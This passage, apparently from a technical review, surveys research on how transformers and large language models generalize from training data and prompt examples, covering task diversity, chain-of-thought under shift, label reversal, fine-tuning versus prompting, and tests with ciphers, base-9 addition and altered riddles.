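At α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the models used the context but memorized nothing. At α = 1, they memorized the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones. Larger values weakened in-context learning. At every α, the models scored at chance on the memory test for characters outside the ten most common. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1. The best value for combining memorization and in-context learning might differ with another model or dataset.

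LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same sequences, never did better than chance at learning from the context, so the data alone were not enough to produce this ability.

Chan and colleagues argue that their models did more than retrieve something from training, because the test characters were new. But matching an image to an earlier one and copying its label was a very common task in the bursty sequences, so the result is compatible with the Bayesian account, in which a prompt selects a familiar task.

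### Choosing among familiar kinds of function

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested this kind of selection directly. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on sequences of the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, where f was a hidden function that changed from one sequence to the next. The model had to predict the output for each new input.

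In one experiment, a model was trained on linear functions, half with 20 nonzero coefficients and half with only 2. It had to work out from the examples which kind of function it was given, but it did about as well on each kind as a model trained on that kind alone. Models trained on one kind did poorly on the other.

The team also trained a model on a mixture of straight lines and cosine waves, and it predicted both well. They then gave it examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, which it had never seen in training. It did reasonably well when one of the two dominated, but its predictions were erratic when both contributed substantially.

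The model's performance declined more gradually as wave frequencies became rarer, rather than dropping suddenly at the edge of the training distribution's support. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately uncommon frequencies but failed at the extremes.

Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining data cover than on any inductive bias toward generalizing. They caution that it is unclear how to define a family of tasks in natural language, or what it would mean to mix two of them. They also trained a version that received numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but it barely learned.

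### How many tasks it takes to generalize

A weighted sum of a line and a wave is a new kind of function. Models can do much better on new tasks of the same kind as their training tasks, if the training tasks are varied enough.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) shows this with linear functions. Each task is a list of weights w, and each example in the prompt is an input x with the output y = w·x plus noise. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different tasks in training and compared the transformer with two ideal predictors.

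A specialist predictor assumes that the hidden task is one of the training tasks. It averages their weights, counting each task according to how well it fits the examples in the prompt. Ridge regression assumes only that large weights are less likely than small ones. It chooses the w that minimizes

Σ (y_k − w·x_k)² + σ²‖w‖²

where σ² is the variance of the noise.

For example, suppose each task is a single slope, the training tasks were slopes of 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt gives the points (1, 5) and (2, 10), which lie on a line with slope 5. The specialist predicts a slope of 3, the closest slope in its training tasks. Ridge regression estimates 25/5.25, or about 4.8.

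With few training tasks, the transformer behaved like the specialist and did very well on those tasks but poorly on new ones. Its behavior changed sharply somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Above that threshold, training on more sequences brought it closer to ridge regression, and it did much better than the specialist on new tasks.

The specialist has the lowest possible average error on the training distribution because it is built from the exact set of tasks in that distribution. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression therefore fits its training distribution slightly worse than the specialist does. The data can't explain why the transformer learns ridge regression instead, so the cause must be the network or the way it learns. A plausible reason is that storing 33,000 tasks takes a lot of capacity, while ridge regression is a single procedure.

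The new tasks in that experiment still came from the same broad distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They trained each model only on points within a certain angle of one pole, then tested it on other parts of the sphere, including points within 5° of the opposite pole.

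Models trained on angles below about 120° did well only in the region they had trained on. Models trained on angles above that did about equally well over the whole sphere. Adding noise to the outputs moved the threshold to about 135°. Changing the number of dimensions or the depth of the network barely changed it.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, not the two-thirds its angle might suggest, so full generalization required training on nearly all the possible tasks. Partial generalization required a much smaller cap. Models trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the surface, did better at the opposite pole than a Bayesian predictor that assumes every task lies in the cap. That predictor can never predict a direction outside the cap, so the transformers did better there by departing from its predictions.

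Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying both the cap's angle and the number of training tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on few tasks did badly even on new tasks inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap did well everywhere.

Specialization can still be useful. When the prompt contained only a few examples, models trained on narrow caps made more accurate predictions on familiar kinds of task than ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about the weights. The models had learned which weights were likely, which helps as long as the task resembles those in training.

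Transformers can also fail on new linear tasks, as they did in an experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager where the test tasks were at right angles to the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the tasks had too little in common, since the usual measure of similarity between two directions is zero at a right angle.

### Reasoning in steps under task, length and format shift

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical question gives a string and two operations to apply, and the model must write the intermediate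 string and then the final one.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which every step and the answer were correct. The team trained the small models from scratch and fine-tuned the two released models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data.

| Test questions | Small models | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operations as in training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01 | 8.52 | 0.01 |
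| One familiar and one unfamiliar operation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. "F2" is an arbitrary symbol, and neither a model nor a person trained only on F1 could know what it does.

New combinations of familiar transformations are a fairer test. Some models were trained to apply F1 twice, F1 then F2, and F2 then F1, and were tested on applying F2 twice. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost never the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute such errors to the models copying the most similar sequence from training.

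Models could also reach the right answer through the wrong steps. Applying F1 and F2 in either order gives the same result. When models were trained on one order and tested on the other, all their answers were correct but all their intermediate steps were wrong, because they applied the operations in the order used in training instead of the order in the question.

Changes of length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings got no question entirely right when the strings had two, three, five or six letters, and they tended to produce four letters when given five. The fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, trained on two-step problems, scored 0% on one-step and three-step problems. Changing the format through random insertions, deletions and replacements at a rate of 5% cut LLaMA3-8B's score from 100% to 32.3%, and Qwen3-14B's to 10.0%.

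A little extra training fixed some of this. Small models fine-tuned on data that included the unseen operations generally learned them quickly, even when these examples made up only about 0.015% of the data. Tu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on word overlap also depended on a small number of examples, but those examples were part of the original training set.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from training and is a "mirage" outside them. They support this with a theorem that limits how much the error can grow:

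test error ≤ training error + 2B · distance + a small sampling term

Here B is the largest possible loss, and the distance between the training and test distributions runs from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees good performance when the distance is small, but it doesn't imply bad performance when the distance is large. Once the distance reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is at least B, and the error can never exceed B.

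### Whether the results apply to large models

Zhao and colleagues report that the pattern held for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and for the two released models. This is their reply to the objection that small models trained on artificial strings reveal little about large ones trained on most of the web. Larger models learned new operations from less data, but they failed in the same way on operations missing from the data.

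The reply addresses model size better than breadth of training. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B had been pretrained on vast amounts of text, but the team then fine-tuned them on roughly 3 million examples of a narrow task. The results show how a broadly trained model behaves after narrow fine-tuning, which can teach it to rely on peculiarities of the new data. Before fine-tuning, both models answered these questions at random, as expected, since nothing explained the symbols. The team did not test whether the models could follow a description of F1 and F2 in the prompt, which is closer to how people use such models.

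Another problem is the lack of variety in the training data, which could contain hundreds of thousands of strings but covered at most about three combinations of operations. Transformers trained on a few linear functions also specialize, but they stop when the training tasks are numerous and varied. To show that chain-of-thought reasoning is brittle in general, the team would have to vary the number of operations and find that the failures persist. They did add a third operation, which reverses the string, and most scores stayed below 11%, but three operations are still very few.

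Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings may not capture the complexity of natural language. Finding out how released models handle altered versions of familiar tasks therefore requires separate tests.

### What decides between two solutions

In these experiments, the inductive bias of pretraining depended on the data. Networks of the same type, all trained to predict what comes next, learned different kinds of solutions. Chan's transformers memorized labels when there were few characters and used the context when there were many. A transformer trained on a few linear functions learned those functions, while one trained on tens of thousands learned a method for finding new ones.

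This makes Yadlowsky's contrast between data coverage and inductive bias too sharp. Coverage affects which solution the learner prefers, but it can't be the whole explanation. Recurrent networks learned something else from the same characters, and transformers learned ridge regression even when another solution fitted their training distribution better. The preference for a general method extended to new members of a familiar family, but not to sums of two families or to directions unrelated to anything in training.

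The thresholds don't transfer to language, where nobody can count the tasks or measure the angle between two of them. Common skills, such as translating between major languages, probably appear in enough variety for a model to learn a general method. A skill that appears in only a few forms could fall below the threshold, even in a model that generalizes well on other skills. If so, a large model's robustness to new tasks would vary by skill, and tests of its common skills would be a poor guide to its rare ones.

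## Which rule a model infers from the examples in a prompt

Outsiders rarely know all the data a large released model was trained on, but they can choose every example in its prompt. If the examples fit two rules equally well, the model's answers to new items on which the rules disagree show which rule it inferred. The prompt is then ambiguous in the same way as the film reviews in which an exclamation mark and a recommendation both predicted the label.

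### Examples that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built such prompts from real datasets. This invented prompt has the same design:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| A moving film with a superb cast. | 1 |
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | 0 |
| I laughed from the first scene to the last. | 1 |
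| Overpriced pizza with a soggy crust. | 0 |
| The best noodles in town. | ? |

A label of 1 could mean "positive" or "about a film". The last review is positive but is about a restaurant, so a model that labels by sentiment answers 1 and a model that labels by topic answers 0.

The real prompts had 16 examples, eight with each label, and the two rules disagreed on all 1,200 test items. The score for a rule h is

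h-accuracy = share of test items on which the model's answer matches rule h

The scores for the two rules add up to 100%. A score near 50% is hard to interpret, because a model that gives the same label to every item also gets 50%.

In January 2023, the team tested the original GPT-3 base model and text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. For each dataset, they compared the standard rule with alternatives based on features such as length or punctuation. The table gives the percentage of test items on which each model followed the standard rule.

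| Standard rule | Alternative rule | Base GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation mark | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Source (film or restaurant site) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Answer to a yes/no question | Average of four alternatives | 38.2 | 73.4 |
| Toxicity | Average of several alternatives | 45.8 | 45.9 |

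Base GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 both nearly always used sentiment rather than punctuation. Si and colleagues describe a strong overall preference for sentiment, but base GPT-3 was almost evenly split between sentiment and source. On pairs of sentences, it mostly used genre or word overlap, while text-davinci-002 favored the standard task. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison can't establish whether instruction training caused the difference.

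### Changing the preference

Si and colleagues then tried four ways of steering the models toward a chosen rule. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful labels, added an instruction, added a short explanation to each example, or swapped half the examples for ones that only the chosen rule labels correctly. The next table shows how often the models followed the alternative rule on reviews when steered toward it.

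| Change to the prompt | Source, base GPT-3 | Source, text-davinci-002 | Punctuation, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Meaningful labels | 99.0 | 99.5 | 3.4 |
| Instruction | 22.4 | 98.9 | about 15 |
| Explanations | 74.2 | 73.6 | 49.5 |
| Examples that contradict sentiment | 99.7 | 99.3 | 2.0 |

Almost any intervention could make text-davinci-002 sort reviews by source, but instructing base GPT-3 to do so made it do so less. This suggests that following a task description depends more on training after pretraining than following examples does.

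Punctuation was much harder to teach. In the last row, half the examples contradicted sentiment, so sentiment predicted the labels no better than chance, while punctuation predicted all 16. The model still followed sentiment 98% of the time. Explanations had the largest effect, but a model that gave every input the same label would also score roughly 49.5%.

A simple choice between two rules doesn't easily explain this. Suppose each rule gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the eight contradictory examples favors punctuation by 19 to 1, and together they favor it by about 17 billion to 1. A Bayesian predictor would still choose sentiment only if its prior odds for sentiment were higher than that. More plausibly, the model treated the task as sentiment with unreliable labels, or made little use of which label went with which review.

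Some rules may also be hard for a model to apply. Base GPT-3 followed the word-overlap rule on 69.5% of the entailment items, but each of the four changes meant to raise that share lowered it. Si and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble recognizing overlap. A model's failure to follow a rule therefore doesn't always show that it prefers another one.

### Spurious cues among the examples

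He had shown early experiments of this kind in the November 2022 talk, and presented an updated version a month later in *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (2022). Here the intended task was always sentiment, and the team added a cue to the examples, such as an exclamation mark after every positive film review. They measured

spurious gap = accuracy when the cue suggests the right answer − accuracy when it suggests the wrong one

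"A story told perfectly!" belongs to the first group and "Complete waste of time!" to the second. A model that ignores the cue has a gap of about zero.

The preliminary results covered two sizes of GPT-3. When half the examples had the cue and it was always right, the smaller model relied on it heavily, while the larger one seemed to infer the intended task. The gap shrank when only 20% of the examples had the cue and it was right 90% of the time. Writing "positive" and "negative" instead of 1 and 0 also helped somewhat.

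Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 32 also reduced the gap, even though the cue was perfectly predictive in both prompts. Fine-tuning a classifier on more data of this kind would add no training signal against using the cue. One possible explanation is that the reviews themselves are evidence about the task, since a long list of film reviews looks more like a sentiment dataset than a short one does, whatever the punctuation.

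Larger models were still vulnerable to some cues. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on natural language inference, using demonstrations in which a grammatical construction was correlated with the answer. GPT-4 was more robust overall, but cues based on certain verbs or on the passive misled both models, and in one case GPT-4's predictions became completely biased. One cue based on relative clauses had little effect on either model. With another, GPT-3.5 got worse while GPT-4 improved.

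### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels in a prompt need to be correct. They ran six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with random labels in place of the correct ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and most models still did better than with no demonstrations.

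Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. When models predicted the label directly, replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible labels and the format. This fits the idea that a prompt selects a task the model already knows, since a film review followed by "positive" identifies the task even if the review is negative.

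Random labels are a mild test, though. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are right by chance, so they give no consistent evidence for any other rule. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong. This preserved at least 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in three of four comparisons, but in the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10%.

### Reversed labels

Examples with reversed labels contradict what the model learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) labeled positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", and reversed the labels for other tasks too. They scored the model's answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the prompt should score far below 50%.

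Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels in the prompt were reversed. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it mostly followed the prompt. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models fell to about chance but no lower. This helps reconcile the result with the earlier study on random labels, because the largest model in that study was the original GPT-3.

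Wei and colleagues also used labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". Models could succeed only by learning from the prompt which label went with which kind of input, and larger models again did better. On two datasets, smaller versions of OpenAI's Codex scored near chance, while the largest exceeded 80% accuracy.

Instruction training made Google's PaLM models better at learning the meaningless labels but worse at following reversed ones. With all labels reversed, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell to 31%, while the instruction-trained versions never went below chance. Instruction training doesn't always have this effect, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-trained and did follow reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored much of the lost ability by fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols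 as labels. The training included no reversed labels, so the models had learned something more general about taking the meaning of labels from the prompt.

The same flexibility makes large models easier to mislead. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reversed a growing share of the labels in the prompt and found that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, with or without instruction tuning. Whether this is a failure depends on why the labels are reversed. The model should follow them if the user is defining a new task, but not if an annotator made mistakes, and the prompt may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

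### Hundreds of examples

In 2023 it seemed that a longer prompt might never fully overcome pretraining. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gave models with 40 to 70 billion parameters as many examples with reversed labels as their prompts could hold. Accuracy on the reversed task rose well above chance, then leveled off clearly below accuracy with ordinary labels. Models learned arbitrary labels faster than reversed ones but more slowly than ordinary ones, as expected if they started with a preference for the ordinary meaning.

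The prompts had reached the maximum length, so the experiment couldn't show what more examples would do. Later models accept far longer prompts, so they can be given hundreds or thousands of examples, which is called many-shot prompting. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that many-shot prompting can overcome biases from pretraining.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used one of Agarwal's tests, in which the prompt swaps the sentiment labels on sentences about finance. The model learned the swapped labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. Short prompts, as well as the models' preferences, may therefore have caused the earlier plateau. A strong preference can still make prompting impractical if it takes hundreds of labeled examples to overcome,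 since a user with that many examples could fine-tune the model instead.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Fine-tuning and prompting can lead the same model to generalize differently from the same text. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then asked it questions whose answers follow from those facts.

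One dataset describes fictional celebrities. The training text gives a name and then a description, such as "the director of a certain film", and the test gives the description and asks for the name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero when it was fine-tuned on the dataset instead.

Chance on this test was 25%, so a score near zero means the model systematically chose wrong names. The dataset also included some celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever the question. It had learned which names tend to end a sentence, a spurious feature of the training set.

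The advantage of prompting was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the words in real facts about animals and objects with nonsense, which kept the structure but removed anything the model could recall. Fine-tuning alone then beat chance on reversed statements, perhaps because related facts supported the same conclusion. Prompting did better than fine-tuning on reversals and on conclusions that combine two facts. It barely helped when the only fact given about a category was the larger category it belongs to.

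The team also combined the two methods. They put the training documents in a prompt, had a model write out what followed from them, and added this text to the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned on the expanded data often did better than prompting alone. The added text contained no new facts, so the original fine-tuning had not taught the model conclusions that it could draw when the documents were in its prompt.

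These tests used a single model, and the nonsense words may have made prompting look worse than it would with ordinary names. The conclusions tested also depend on the meaning of words like "more" and "all", which the model had already learned in pretraining.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used examples that have no meaning. They made artificial grammars that generate strings of tokens, such as digits, and gave examples of valid strings to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They scored each model by the chance that it gives a valid string a higher probability than an invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each invalid string differed from a valid one by a single edit.

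Fine-tuning usually did better than prompting on new strings from the same grammar. When the team changed some of the grammar's rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only with the grammar closest to the original. The contrast with Lampinen's results makes sense if prompting's advantage comes largely from using what the model already knows, since that knowledge is of little use on meaningless strings.

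Prompting also depended more than fine-tuning on which tokens the strings contained. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but used tokens that barely appear in pretraining text, in-context learning performed worst in the model they tested, while fine-tuning was more stable. A model can thus do poorly on a new pattern that the prompt defines clearly, because the pattern's symbols are rare.

Ghosh and colleagues measured whether the same strings were easy or hard for a model under fine-tuning and prompting. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They suggest fine-tuning when the test data come from the training distribution. Otherwise, prompting may be safer because it leaves the model's general abilities intact.

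Fine-tuning still has an advantage when the task contradicts a model's strong preference. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to answer "no" where "yes" was correct and vice versa. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did significantly better, especially when the training items contained demonstrations. With fewer than ten examples, however, fine-tuning looked good partly because its answers were close to random, while the prompted models gave the correct answer to the original problem without reversing it.

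### When examples correct a learned expectation

A prompt is most useful when a model can already apply the intended rule but normally uses another one. A picture of a three-legged peacock is a good test. A model can answer "How many legs?" either by counting or by recognizing a bird and recalling that birds have two. Both methods give the same answer for nearly every photograph in its training data.

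Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested recent vision-language models on ordinary images and on edited ones, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 27.2 percentage points on edited images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both.

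Demonstrations raised overall accuracy by 9.7 to 30.3 points across five families of models with roughly 30 billion parameters. Smaller models improved less, and on one task the 8-billion-parameter model did worse on edited images with demonstrations than without them. Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can bring out an ability that a learned expectation was overriding, but help little if the ability is weak or absent.

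On the counting task, the largest model gained 29.4 points on edited animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. Recalling the usual number of legs is a good strategy for ordinary animals, especially for a model that sometimes miscounts. The demonstrations included edited animals, which may also have biased the model toward answers that suit edited animals. Demonstrations that improve accuracy on unusual images can therefore reduce overall accuracy if most of the images users send are ordinary.

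The choice of examples matters as well as the number. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave models with 30 and 235 billion parameters either examples that fit several rules or examples that pointed to one. On both tasks, the models were more accurate with examples that pointed to one rule, and this advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. When the examples are ambiguous, the model falls back on its existing preference among the rules, and adding more ambiguous examples may do little to change that.

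### When the examples add a bias

Demonstrations can also introduce a preference the model didn't otherwise have. Liu prompted six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) with eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy on such items was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51–86% when the prompt had equal numbers of each label. Qwen3-8B still answered 42% correctly when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

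Liu then labeled the examples with five nonsense words. The models gave those words 42–67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers, and that this is inconsistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

The second conclusion seems too strong. If every example has one of five odd labels, it is reasonable to expect another, and eight identical labels are good evidence for a task whose answer never changes, as Liu acknowledges. The evidence from inside one small Llama model is more revealing. Its middle layers encoded the right answer almost every time, and later layers replaced it. The examples had not made the description of the dog any harder to understand. The models were also small and mostly untrained in following instructions. Using its intended chat format reduced one instruction-trained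 model's loss of accuracy to 18 points.

Correct and varied labels don't remove the problem entirely. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of demonstrations and gave each altered input its correct answer, but accuracy on sentiment, logic and math problems could still fall substantially, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks. Checking that every example is correct therefore doesn't show that a prompt will help.

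A single irrelevant example can change how a model interprets a question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model's answers to an awkwardly worded Russian question that was meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples, the model gave the number of eggs. After one example, which asked what year Pushkin was born, it gave the breeding season. After two short examples, it gave the incubation time. The Pushkin example may have suggested that the answer should be a date, although one question can't show how often this happens.

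## Familiar tasks altered, and unfamiliar languages

Ambiguous examples in a prompt show which rule a model prefers. Other tests state the rule outright. Researchers take a task that models do well and change a detail so that the task is rarer in ordinary text but still takes the same steps to solve. A model that has learned the steps should do about as well on the altered task as on the original.

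### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and decoding shifts each letter back. Shifting by 12 places is no harder than shifting by 13, but the 13-place cipher, known as rot-13, is over 100 times as common in Internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the 13-place version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." For the 12-place version it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words of the wrong answer each have the right number of letters, so GPT-4 seems to have used part of the message and filled in the rest with plausible English.

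McCoy and colleagues had predicted errors like this from the nature of pretraining. A model that learns to predict Internet text, they argued, should be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. It should also be more accurate when the right answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects. These are some of GPT-4's results, in percent:

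| What varied | Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into a common or rare variant of Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |
| Answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51 | 13 |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| Input | Encoding a sentence in rot-13 | 21 | 11 |

Each of these problems has one right answer, but how probable that answer is as English can still affect the model's response, though only if the model is unsure what the cipher says. Suppose its decoding favors the right sentence over a wrong one by 50 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as probable in ordinary text. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 20 to 1 for the wrong sentence.

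McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, so that there would be errors to compare. The low scores therefore aren't typical of GPT-4, and the evidence is the difference between the two columns.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to think before it answers. It did much better on rare tasks. It was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for ordinary acronyms, which use the first.

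The old pattern returned on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also generated far more thinking on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. The amount of thinking barely differed on the other three pairs of tasks.

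McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's thinking is also generated text, so it may drift toward probable wording just as an answer does. They write that one possible remedy is to give the model a component that involves no probabilities, such as a program that runs Python code.

### Addition in base 9

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second column counts nines instead of tens. To add 35 and 47, you first add 5 and 7. That makes twelve, or one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 83 instead of the 82 you would get in base 10, but the method is the same.

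In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this and ten other altered tasks to separate general skills from habits that work only under the usual conditions. For each task, they checked whether the model understood the change. In arithmetic, they asked it for the next number, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent on two-digit addition when it worked step by step.

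| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Adding, no demonstrations | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Adding, 1 demonstration | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| Adding, 16 demonstrations | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually understood what base 9 was but still got most of the additions wrong. A single demonstration brought its accuracy in base 8 close to perfect, which suggests that GPT-4 already had the skill and needed only a reminder of how to use it. Accuracy in base 9 improved much more slowly. One demonstration lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, possibly because those bases use letters as extra digits.

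Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered tasks may be harder as well as rarer. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10, for example, and base 11 requires an extra symbol. But difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-4, without demonstrations, did much better in base 16 than in base 9, since base 16 is further from base 10 and needs six extra symbols. Exposure in training is the more likely explanation, because base 16 is common in computing.

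Other tasks gave similar results. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the first four moves of a chess game were legal, either with the usual starting position or with the knights and bishops swapped. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6% with the swap, even though it always stated the new starting positions correctly.

On most tasks, the same models did best under ordinary and altered conditions, and the same problems were usually harder. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. That seems right, because a model that only recited would have done no better than chance in base 9, and one with a fully general method would not have lost 60 points.

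### Puzzles without the trick

A model may have memorized the answer to a well-known puzzle, and a small change to the puzzle can make that answer wrong. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. In one, a man has to measure out 4 liters of water to escape, but one of his jugs already contains 4 liters, so he doesn't have to pour anything.

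Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the best models were almost perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and the reverse was true of only 3. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 generates reasoning before it answers, but the two models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

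Some of the answer keys are debatable. In a classic problem, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is zero. A model that answers 3/4 may be reciting the original answer, or it may have taken the odd wording for a mistake. In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald, and graders had to reject the answer that the river was frozen. It is also hard to explain why Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, scored 49.7%, far above GPT-4o. Qwen may have memorized fewer of the original puzzles, but the study did not test this.

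Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used a more careful design with a human comparison. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the story needs no explanation.

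They gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each. They also gave six items each to 100 adults, three of each kind.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People tended to take the genuine riddles too literally, whereas 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there wasn't one. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and the drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

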